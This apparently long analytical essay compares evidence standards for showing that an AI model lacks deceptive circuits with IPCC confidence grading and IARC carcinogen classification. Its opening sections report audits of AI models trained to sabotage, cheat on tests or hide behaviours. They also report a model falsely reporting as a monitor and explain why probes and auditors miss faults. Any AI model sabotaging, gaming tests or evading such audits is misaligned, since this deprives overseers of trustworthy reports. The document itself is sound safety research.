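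On the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, five interpretability tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which steered the target's activations toward honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

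I would treat the 42% as a sign of how far the field was from 9.5% in early 2026, not as an estimate for a present-day audit of M. AuditBench was easier than a real audit in some ways. The auditor knew there was something to find, and it had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow training like AuditBench's leaves readable traces in a model, which faults from ordinary training may not. But the job was harder in other ways, because the auditor was a weak model by current standards and had to identify the exact behaviour, whereas a developer might be content to learn that something was wrong. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery or growing more peppy as a conversation goes on, also aren't strategic deception.

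In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. It mixed these with two benign versions and ran a lighter form of the audit it uses before releasing a model. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

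A score of three out of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and the researchers had not tried to teach these saboteurs to hide. The audit was also purely behavioural, so it can support a claim about M's internals only indirectly. The audit does show that assuming no false alarms is optimistic, because one of the benign models, while acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report that a real audit would have had to follow up.

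Without the human, the agent would have flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Similarly, one hidden behaviour in AuditBench was cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. An interpretability tool found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, and the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. In both experiments, the auditor failed to use a clue it had. A miss rate therefore applies to a whole procedure, including the person or agent who interprets the results, and a developer can't take one from a paper that tested the tool alone.

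Newer interpretability tools may do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural-language readouts beat the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark, and could succeed without seeing the target's training data. But the benchmark uses one deliberately misaligned model, so it can't provide a miss rate across different faults. Shone and Dunlap found that access to individual neurons helps an auditor uncover hidden behaviours, partly because the auditor can compare each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. The developer of M could compare it with an earlier version too, but ordinary training changes so much at once that a deceptive circuit might not stand out.

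### Probes, and the problem of labels

Researchers can run a deception probe on thousands of examples and count the errors, so it seems easier to evaluate than an audit, but there are two complications.

The first is that researchers often report how well a probe separates two groups rather than its miss rate, which depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a probe has a separation score of 99%, roughly the level that MacDiarmid and colleagues reached on sleeper agents, and its readings for deceptive and honest messages follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of honest messages, the probe misses about 17% of deceptive ones. A company that processes a million messages a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 1,000, but the probe would miss about 42% of deceptive messages.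 These miss rates only cover messages in which M is actually deceiving someone, so the probe can't detect a deceptive circuit if its trigger never comes up.

The second complication is that nobody can be sure which examples are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. Many existing test sets put a model in a fictional scene. In one example from a benchmark called MASK, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving anyone, since it may have been writing fiction as a novelist does.

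The researchers found other ambiguous cases. When a user said that a correct answer would help them build a bioweapon and asked for a single letter, Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. Because the model disclosed what it was doing, it is unclear whether this counts as deception. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it maintained this so firmly that they think the instruction may have changed what it believed, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was sincere.

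Mislabelled examples can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a test set has 100 examples labelled deceptive, of which 60 are really role-play. A probe that flags 55 of the 60 and only 10 of the 40 real cases has a measured miss rate of 35%, but it misses 75% of the real deception. Mislabelling could also make a probe look worse than it is, if the probe correctly ignores role-play and researchers count that as a failure.

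One remedy is to take labels from a model's written reasoning, since there is little doubt that a model is being deceptive when it writes down a plan to mislead someone. Smith and colleagues consider this useful but incomplete, because it labels all unwritten deception as honest. A probe that only recognises written plans would get a perfect score on these labels. This remedy is also getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

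Model organisms don't fully solve the labelling problem either. Researchers know what they trained an organism to do but may not know why it does it. Smith and colleagues ask whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone or just carrying out a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, the 99% score is evidence about detecting reflexes and may not carry over to a model that plans its lies.

### What the laboratories conclude

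Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped aiming for the kind of evidence needed to show that a model has no deceptive circuit. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving more immediate problems. In a companion post, it describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". The team therefore chose goals that don't depend on high-confidence explanations, which it contrasts with attempts to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system is aligned.

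Its preferred alternative is "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model puts a security hole into monitoring code, for example, researchers would gather evidence on whether it was scheming or confused. They would have only one event to explain and a few hypotheses to compare, so they wouldn't need to search the whole model. In a safety case, such an investigation could produce a rebutting defeater, since one well-documented case of scheming would refute the claim that M has no deceptive circuit. Finding that M wasn't scheming in that one case would do little to support the claim.

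Anthropic's team reached a similar view a year later, but is more hopeful about readouts. Lindsey says that such tools are proving tractable and now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A second detection method can still be useful if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose a behavioural audit misses 42% of faults, as the best AuditBench tool did, and an interpretability method catches half of the rest. The combined miss rate is 21%, so if neither method finds a fault, a 10% prior probability of one falls to 2.3%, compared with 4.5% after the audit alone. If both methods miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Google DeepMind expects interpretability to fail in different places from other methods, and AuditBench offers some support for this. On one set of models that were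 secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the auditing agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words, though it found it in 15 of 16 with a behavioural tool. When the hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the interpretability tools helped, while the agent found it with a behavioural tool in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

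## How does the UN climate panel grade its findings?

A developer that has run an audit, trained a probe and collected readouts has several kinds of imperfect evidence for one claim and must choose a word to describe the result. Climate scientists have had a similar task since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment. The panel reviews existing research in cycles of about seven years. According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for two workshops on its methods, the scientists who write a report judge how much confidence each finding deserves. The panel's 195 member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

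The panel's authors have worked from the same four-page guidance note since 2010. It defines two scales: confidence, which grades the certainty of the evidence, and likelihood, which gives a probability.

### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The IPCC advises them that evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality evidence agree, so ten papers that reanalyse one set of ocean measurements should count for less than ten papers based on independent measurements.

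The panel lists mechanistic understanding, theory, data, models and expert judgement as examples of types of evidence. A physical account of how carbon dioxide traps heat therefore counts as evidence in its own right, and a circuit analysis could in principle count too. But the guidance doesn't specify how much weight each type should get. Two teams could both follow it even if one treated a well-understood mechanism as nearly decisive and the other waited for measurements.

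Authors also rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, explain that agreement is higher when the scientific community regards the evidence as well established, and lower when the findings are speculative or competing. Agreement differs from consistency, because three small studies may reach the same result while most specialists remain unconvinced.

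The two ratings together support a level of confidence, which can be "very low", "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". More evidence and more agreement both tend to raise it, but there is no formula, and two teams that both report "medium evidence, high agreement" could choose different levels. The panel does have rules about when to give a level at all:

- If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors give a level of confidence or a probability.
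- If only one of the two has the top rating, they do so when possible, and otherwise report the two ratings.
- If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings.

These rules cover six of the nine possible combinations. Authors have to use their own judgement for the other three, such as medium evidence with medium agreement.

The panel tells authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80% or any other number. It also tells them to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern and to explain why they are presenting such a finding. They can state a finding as fact if the evidence for it is overwhelming.

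The chapter should contain what the panel calls a traceable account for every grade, describing the evidence and agreement and how the authors weighed them. A reader who doubts a "medium" grade can then look up the reasons for it. The panel also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors may stay too close to the figures in previous reports. It suggests that authors each write down their own assessment before the group discusses the finding.

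### When authors may give a likelihood

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms. Authors may use three more when appropriate, marked here with an asterisk.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
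| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the ranges overlap. An outcome with a probability of 97% is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely", and the panel asks authors to choose the wording that gives readers the most information. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so authors needn't argue over whether 65% is "likely". When authors know enough to give a range such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution, the panel prefers that to these words.

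"About as likely as not" means that the authors have grounds for putting the probability between 33% and 66%. It is easy to misuse as a way of saying "we don't know". An author who has no idea of the probability should report the weak evidence instead.

What authors may report depends on how much they know about the quantity in question. The panel distinguishes six situations.

| What the authors know | What they report |
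|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are obscure or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range for it | A likelihood for that range if possible, otherwise confidence only |
| A probability for an event or range | A likelihood, for which confidence should be "high" or "very high" |
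| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be "high" or "very high" |

A likelihood therefore requires a basis for the number and, normally, at least high confidence in the finding. Readers may not notice this rule, because authors needn't state their confidence when it is high or very high. In an IPCC report, "very unlikely" with no stated confidence is supposed to mean "at most 10%, and we have good grounds for saying so". If authors have lower confidence, they should state it next to the likelihood.

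The conditions for assigning a likelihood are less strict than they sound. The probability can come from a statistical analysis, a set of model runs or a structured survey of expert opinion. The guidance also says only that confidence "should" be high, and authors sometimes assign a likelihood to a finding in which they have only medium confidence.

### One finding, step by step

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. The panel's Sixth Assessment Report put it at about 3°C. In *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of one proposal for reforming the two scales, Harris describes how the panel reached this estimate.

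Earlier assessments had relied mainly on climate models. The sixth drew on understanding of physical processes, temperature records from instruments, reconstructions of ancient climates, and "emergent constraints", which are relationships across climate models that let researchers use present-day observations to narrow down future warming. Each has a weakness. The instrumental record is direct but short, and scientists don't know exactly how much aerosol pollution has affected it. Ancient climates offer a much longer view, but researchers have to reconstruct both the temperatures and what drove them.

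The lines of evidence are stronger together than any one is alone because their weaknesses differ. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that climate sensitivity is below 2°C, and one line of evidence is four times as probable if the true value is above 2°C as if it is below. The probability of a value below 2°C then falls from 50% to 20%. A second, independent line of the same strength lowers it to about 6%. If both lines depended on the same mistaken assumption, the second would add little or nothing, which is why the panel emphasizes independence so heavily.

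The panel reasoned in this way about values below 2°C, although it combined the evidence by judgement rather than in one formal calculation. It concluded that climate sensitivity is "likely" between 2.5 and 4°C and "very likely" between 2 and 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper end of the wider range. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, which leaves at most 10% for values below 2°C and above 5°C combined. Readers can see from the "medium" rating that the evidence is weaker at the upper end, which matters most to anyone planning for severe warming.

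A confidence rating can also show progress that a likelihood would hide. In 1990 the panel estimated that doubling atmospheric CO2 would eventually cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. It gave the same range in 2013, when far more research supported it. A reader who saw only the two ranges would not know that the evidence had improved.

### Improbable outcomes

The panel encourages authors to describe the tails of a distribution, meaning its extreme values, with numbers if possible and in words if not, because even a small chance of a very large or irreversible harm can be a serious risk. It also notes that authors can frame a finding to minimise either false positives or false negatives, and that this choice affects which information they emphasise.

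One of the panel's findings that Kause and colleagues used in their survey concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents. The panel judged its abrupt transition or collapse this century "very unlikely" in the scenarios considered, with high confidence. "Very unlikely" allows a probability as high as 10%. "High confidence" means that there are good grounds for that 10% limit, not that the probability is lower.

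The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0 to 1%, so it applies to both a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-ten-million chance. Authors who want to be more precise about a rare catastrophe have to add a number, and often they can't. Kopp and colleagues describe future sea-level change as having both quantifiable and unquantifiable uncertainties, and a probability range can cover only the quantifiable ones.

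The panel suggests grading a cause and its effect separately when doubt about the cause would obscure what scientists know about the effect. For example, scientists may have little idea whether an ice sheet will collapse but know fairly well how far the sea would rise if it did.

People react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so the panel suggests that authors consider giving both figures. It also cites evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. If so, readers may take "very unlikely" to mean one probability for a mild drought and another for a collapsing ice sheet.

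### The dispute over how the scales fit together

The guidance leaves it unclear how the two scales interact when authors apply both to one quantity. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the panel said with high confidence that climate sensitivity was "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and with medium confidence that it was "very unlikely" above 6°C. The first statement implies that the chance of a value outside that range, and therefore of one above 6°C, is at most about a third. The panel presumably had high confidence in that too, so it seems to have had both high and medium confidence about values above 6°C.

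As a solution, Helgeson, Bradley and Hill proposed in 2018 that confidence should attach to a statement about a probability, not to the outcome itself. Authors can then have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most a third. They can be more confident in the second statement because it allows a wider range of probabilities.

Their model works with sets of probability distributions, each of which spreads a total probability of 100% over the possible values. The authors of a report sort the distributions into tiers, where M₀ holds the most plausible ones, M₁ the next most plausible, and so on. They then form nested sets by adding one tier at a time:

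L₀ = M₀, L₁ = M₀ ∪ M₁, L₂ = M₀ ∪ M₁ ∪ M₂, …

Each set corresponds to a level of confidence. To find the probability of an outcome x at level i, authors look up what every distribution p in Lᵢ says about x and report the lowest and highest values:

range for x at level i = [min p(x), max p(x)], over all p in Lᵢ

In the example that Harris takes from their work, the set L₀ contains two distributions and stands for medium confidence. One gives almost no chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C, and the other gives just under 10%, so the authors would report "very unlikely (medium confidence)". L₁ adds three more distributions and stands for high confidence. If one of those gave a 25% chance, the range would widen to 0–25%, and the authors would report "unlikely (high confidence)". Each set contains the one before it, so a higher level of confidence can't produce a narrower range.

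Bradley, Helgeson and Hill had already asked how such findings should inform decisions in a 2017 paper, *Climate Change Assessments*. With nested ranges, a city designing a flood barrier could plan for the wide, high-confidence range, while a farmer choosing next year's seed might accept the narrower, lower-confidence one.

Harris argues that the panel can't use this model coherently, because it isn't clear what the probabilities are. If they were objective chances, like those of a die, confidence could coherently express how sure the authors are that the right distribution is in the set. But that reading doesn't fit climate science, because distributions for climate sensitivity differ mainly due to gaps in scientists' knowledge rather than physical randomness.

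The probabilities could instead express the authors' degrees of belief, given all the evidence. Harris sees two problems with this reading. First, nobody has worked out such distributions for most climate quantities. Sherwood and colleagues made one of the first attempts for climate sensitivity in 2020, and acknowledged that their calculation used a single prior and assumed that the lines of evidence were independent. Second, even if authors had many such distributions, there is no principled way to rank them. They would all reflect the same evidence, so none would have more evidence behind it than another.

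Each published study typically uses only part of the evidence, such as the instrumental record. Harris argues that the distribution from such a study doesn't represent anyone's overall belief about climate sensitivity, and that authors who avoided this work by building a range from several of these distributions would get an arbitrary pair of numbers.

In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply that these objections rest on two misunderstandings. They defend trading precision for confidence, and blame opposition to it on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the panel's work. They also say they never committed themselves to a particular procedure for producing confidence judgements, and that the Sixth Assessment Report in any case used a version of the one Harris criticises.

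Part of the proposal is hard to reject. If a probability is at most 10%, it is also at most a third, so nobody can reasonably be more confident of the first statement than of the second. That holds wherever the distributions come from, and it gives reviewers a simple way to check a set of findings for contradictions. Harris's objections have more force against the procedure for filling the sets. Bradley and colleagues say they aren't committed to a particular procedure, which protects the model but leaves authors without a rule for where "medium" confidence ends and "high" begins. A team could therefore follow the model and still have no better reason than before for rating its confidence "high".

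Mach and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy in 2017, which Harris describes as dropping the confidence scale altogether. That would end the confusion between the scales, but readers could no longer distinguish a well-supported "likely" from a poorly supported one.

### How people read the terms

A published table of ranges only helps if people remember it or have it in front of them. Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in several countries to put numbers on likelihood terms from IPCC reports. According to a summary of this work by Kause and colleagues, readers tend to place the terms closer to 50% than the panel intends. Printing the range beside the term reduces this and makes readers' answers more alike.

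The panel defines "very likely" as a 90–100% chance, which leaves at most a 10% chance that the outcome won't occur. A reader who takes the term to mean 70% puts that chance at 30%, at least three times what the panel meant. A report can show the intended range by printing "very likely (90–100%)", which adds only a few characters.

In 2018, Kause and colleagues invited authors from the Sixth Assessment cycle to take an online survey to find out whether the people who write the reports do any better. The survey was opened by 346 authors, though many skipped questions. Familiarity with the guidance varied by discipline. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 50% of engineers.

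In the survey, the experts assigned confidence levels to various combinations of evidence and agreement. They generally gave higher levels for better evidence and more agreement, as the panel intends, with slightly more weight on evidence. The panel tells authors to report only the two ratings when both are low, but 88% of the experts gave a confidence level in that case anyway, perhaps because the form had a box for it.

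They also estimated a probability range for "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the panel's own range.

| Wording | Answers within the panel's range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

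The scoring was strict. An expert who took "likely" to mean 60–90% would have been marked wrong, even though the panel calls its boundaries fuzzy. But strict scoring can't explain why accuracy fell so sharply when "medium confidence" replaced "high confidence", because the panel's range for "likely" is the same in both cases. With medium confidence, the experts gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%, as if lower confidence meant a less extreme probability.

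Kause and colleagues contrast this result with the nested model, in which a wider range goes with higher confidence, but the two may be reconcilable. An expert who reads "very unlikely (medium confidence)" and answers "up to 20%" may be giving the range they would accept with high confidence. If so, the expert understands the trade-off between range and confidence but is not using the panel's definition of "very unlikely".

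Even specialists can mix up the definitions. In their own text, Kause and colleagues give the range for "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10%, which is the range for "very unlikely", and give "very likely" the range for "likely". *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* proposes that the panel routinely use "more likely than not" because courts use that standard. It confuses the confidence scale with the likelihood scale by treating "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", although the panel tells authors not to read confidence as a probability.

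Some authors object to the scales themselves. One respondent reported evidence and agreement separately because they couldn't be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Another asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" No survey or model run could supply that likelihood, because the question is about which framework to use.

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, examined the language of three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice, and interviewed some of their authors. The use of confidence terms had risen significantly in earlier reports and kept rising in these three, but the distinctions between the scales still confused authors. Kause and colleagues report that some interviewees treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgement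 about the quality of a likelihood estimate.

Kause and colleagues also note that "high confidence" has become more common since 1990. The science may have improved, or authors may be leaving out more low-confidence findings, which the panel discourages them from presenting outside areas of major concern. Counting the terms can't show which explanation is right or how often the findings proved correct.

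### The seventh assessment

The panel is now working on its Seventh Assessment Report. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of the volume on physical science between 10 August and 2 October. Work on the report still appears to start from the 2010 guidance, which the background document for the February workshops cites as the basis for confidence statements. The background document, which the panel has not endorsed, describes GRADE, medicine's scheme for rating evidence, as complementary to the panel's guidance and suggests that ideas from each could improve the other.

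In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx argued in 2024 that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards of the health sciences. In January 2026, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues proposed an updated framework for quantitative studies of how well past climate policies have worked. The group includes Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance. They say in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that the present guidance is difficult to apply and often leads to confidence statements based on expert judgement instead of a transparent, repeatable process. They would have IPCC authors start from systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies according to a stated method, and they offer intermediate steps for topics without such reviews.

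## How does the WHO's cancer agency turn evidence into hazard groups?

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, uses a table to turn ratings of evidence into hazard groups. Its experts rate three kinds of evidence about whether something can cause cancer, and the table assigns each combination of ratings to one of four groups. The climate panel has no such formula for turning its ratings of evidence into a level of confidence.

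IARC has evaluated more than 1,000 "agents" since 1971, including chemicals, viruses, radiation and occupations such as painting. It describes its current procedure in the preamble to the Monographs, the series that contains the evaluations (IARC, 2019). *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of agents in each of the top three groups.

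- Group 1, carcinogenic to humans: 135 agents
- Group 2A, probably carcinogenic to humans: 98 agents
- Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic to humans: 329 agents

Group 3 is for agents that are "not classifiable", and holds almost everything else.

For each volume, a new Working Group of outside experts evaluates the agents at a meeting of about eight days. IARC keeps people with conflicts of interest out of the evaluation. Subgroups review each kind of evidence, and then all the experts meet to agree on the ratings and the overall hazard group.

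### Rating the evidence

The experts call the evidence from studies of people "sufficient" if it establishes that the agent causes cancer, which requires ruling out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". Confounding occurs when something that accompanies the exposure causes the cancers, for example if workers who handle a solvent also tend to smoke. If a causal explanation is credible but the experts can't rule out these alternatives, the evidence is "limited". It is "inadequate" if the studies are too poor or inconsistent to support a conclusion either way, or if there aren't any.

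Each type of cancer gets its own rating. In 2025 a Working Group found sufficient evidence that automotive gasoline causes bladder cancer and one form of adult leukaemia, but only limited evidence for the most common childhood leukaemia. Many of the childhood studies relied on parents to report past exposure, and parents of a sick child may remember more than other parents. Other studies avoided this problem by measuring how far families lived from petrol stations, but most of those covered childhood leukaemia as a whole rather than its most common type. Only the highest rating for any cancer counts in the table, so gasoline is in Group 1.

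Evidence from animals is usually sufficient if the agent causes malignant tumours in two species, in two independent studies of one species, or in both sexes in one well-conducted study. Weaker results, such as an increase in benign tumours only, count as limited.

Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent might cause cancer, and the experts rate it "strong", "limited" or "inadequate". "Strong" refers to the evidence, not to the agent's potency. The experts must also specify what the evidence supports. It may show that the agent behaves like known carcinogens, or that it belongs to a class with a member already in Group 1 or 2A. It may also show that the mechanism by which the agent causes tumours in animals does not operate in humans, which weakens the case that it causes cancer in humans.

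### Key characteristics of carcinogens

To judge whether an agent behaves like known carcinogens, the experts look for ten "key characteristics". A carcinogen may have one or several of them:

1. It reacts readily with molecules such as DNA, or the body turns it into something that does.
2. It damages genetic material.
3. It interferes with DNA repair or makes the genome unstable.
4. It changes how cells switch genes on and off.
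5. It causes oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that can damage cells.
6. It causes chronic inflammation.
7. It suppresses the immune system.
8. It acts through receptors, the proteins that let cells respond to hormones and other signals.
9. It makes cells able to divide indefinitely.
10. It alters how cells grow, die or obtain nutrients.

According to *Mapping assays to the key characteristics of carcinogens to support decision-making*, experts at a 2012 IARC workshop drew up the list of key characteristics by examining how the agents in Group 1 cause cancer. With the list, IARC doesn't have to establish a complete chain of events from exposure to tumour. Every Working Group also searches under the same headings, so reviewers can see which characteristics nobody has studied.

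A list drawn from known carcinogens shows what they have in common, but not how often non-carcinogens have the same features. IARC acknowledges this problem for oxidative stress, which non-carcinogens can also cause, and advises caution unless the agent also has other key characteristics. In the terms used earlier for probes, the workshop's method could find characteristics with a low miss rate, but it couldn't measure their false alarm rate.

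### The combination table

IARC gives the most weight to mechanistic evidence from people exposed to the agent, followed by evidence from human cells or tissue, and then by evidence from other experimental systems such as laboratory animals. In the table below, "strong" refers to evidence of key characteristics unless otherwise noted.

| Studies of people | Studies of animals | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
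|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems, limited, or inadequate | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissue | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any source | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
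| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only, limited, or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any source | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3 |
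| Any other combination | | | 3 |

Mechanistic evidence can move an agent across the whole scale. Suppose an agent clearly causes tumours in rats and mice, but nobody has studied cancer in people exposed to it. Without strong mechanistic evidence, it goes into Group 2B. Strong mechanistic evidence in human cells would raise it to 2A, and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people would raise it to Group 1. Strong evidence that the animal mechanism doesn't operate in humans would lower it to Group 3.

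Experts still need judgement to use the table. They have to decide whether they have ruled out bias with "reasonable confidence", and whether results are coherent enough to be "strong". In exceptional cases, a Working Group may choose a different hazard group from the one in the table if it clearly explains why. The table mainly makes disagreements easier to locate, because two experts who want different hazard groups must disagree about at least one of the three ratings or about whether to make an exception.

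### From adjustment to equal evidence

Mechanistic evidence has gained influence in stages. From 1982, Working Groups could move an agent to a higher group if quick laboratory tests showed that it damaged genes, Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019) report in *The IARC Monographs*. According to *Health effects research and regulation of diesel exhaust*, Working Groups used mechanistic evidence case by case until 1991, mainly to move agents up. That year, IARC convened experts who proposed criteria for using such evidence to move an agent up or down.

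Until 2019, experts first used the human and animal studies to choose a preliminary group, then considered whether mechanistic evidence justified changing it. *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity* (Williamson, 2019) cites benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, as an agent that moved up in this way, while D-limonene, which gives citrus peel its smell, moved down.

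The 2019 procedure combines all three kinds of evidence in one step. An advisory group of 21 experts recommended this change because animal cancer studies were becoming less common and mechanistic studies more common. People may also not have been exposed to a new chemical for long enough to develop cancer. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) therefore treats mechanistic studies as an independent stream of evidence.

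The change also affects how agents are classified. Williamson notes that under the 2018 rules, mechanistic evidence alone could not move an agent out of Group 3. It can now put an agent in 2B, or in 2A if the agent belongs to a class that includes a known or probable carcinogen. Agents with limited human evidence now face a stricter test for 2A, which usually requires support from two of the three streams of evidence. IARC hasn't revised its older classifications to match, so two agents in Group 2A may have met different standards.

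### Dioxin goes up

TCDD is the most potent of the dioxins, a family of toxic chlorine compounds. At a meeting in February 1997, IARC moved it from Group 2B to Group 1. *Dioxin Revisited* reports that IARC rated the evidence of cancer as limited in people and sufficient in animals. The experts relied on extensive evidence that TCDD acts through the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, a protein found in humans and animals. Heavily exposed people also had tissue concentrations of TCDD similar to those in rats that developed tumours. IARC had already placed ethylene oxide, a gas that damages genes, in Group 1 in 1994, with limited human evidence and mechanistic support.

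TCDD was an unusual case because it seemed to increase cancer in general. Tumours appeared in different organs in different animal species, and the human studies showed a small increase in all cancers combined. *TCDD and cancer* points out that the experts also used the receptor to explain why they looked at all cancers together. The same mechanism therefore supported both their interpretation of the human studies and the move to a higher hazard group, so a mistake about the receptor would have weakened both.

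Cole and colleagues made part of this criticism in 2003, when they said there was only weak evidence that the receptor causes cancer in many organs. They also argued that exposed people had no overall increase in cancer and that IARC had been inconsistent in choosing which groups to count as highly exposed. Some members of the 1997 panel replied that newer studies supported their decision, including a study of US workers in which cancer rose with exposure.

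*Five decades of occupational cancer epidemiology* reports that IARC now rates the human evidence on TCDD as sufficient for all cancers combined. TCDD would therefore belong in Group 1 even without the mechanistic evidence. The newer rating supports the 1997 decision, but it is not an independent check because IARC made both judgements.

### DEHP goes down and comes back

Di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate, or DEHP, makes PVC plastic flexible. IARC once considered it possibly carcinogenic because it causes liver tumours in rats and mice. In February 2000 a Working Group moved it down to Group 3, despite rating the animal evidence as sufficient.

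IARC gave three reasons. First, DEHP appeared to cause the tumours without damaging DNA, by a process that involves peroxisomes multiplying. Peroxisomes are small structures inside cells that help break down fats. Second, researchers had observed this multiplication in rats and mice under the conditions that produced tumours. Third, they had not found it in cultured human liver cells or in the livers of exposed monkeys and other primates. The Working Group concluded that the mechanism behind the liver tumours was "not relevant to humans".

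The experts had good evidence that a receptor called PPARα was involved. Mice without it did not show the usual liver response to DEHP. Human livers contained much less of it than mouse livers, and in one study of 20 human livers, none had more than a tenth of the mouse level.

The evidence that tumours required this receptor was much thinner and came from a different chemical, WY-14,643. All six normal mice given it developed liver tumours. Nine treated mice without the receptor had no recorded tumours, but three died and weren't evaluated. Even if the other six had no tumours, the 95% upper bound on their true tumour rate would be about 39%. The experiment shows that the receptor matters a great deal, but it can't exclude a second, weaker route to cancer. IARC nonetheless called the process "absolutely dependent" on the receptor.

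There was also little human evidence. The Working Group had results from the liver cells of 12 people, and nobody had adequately examined the livers of people exposed to DEHP. The only study of cancer in exposed workers was too small to detect a plausible increase. In 2001 Ronald Melnick, of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, questioned the reasoning behind the downgrade.

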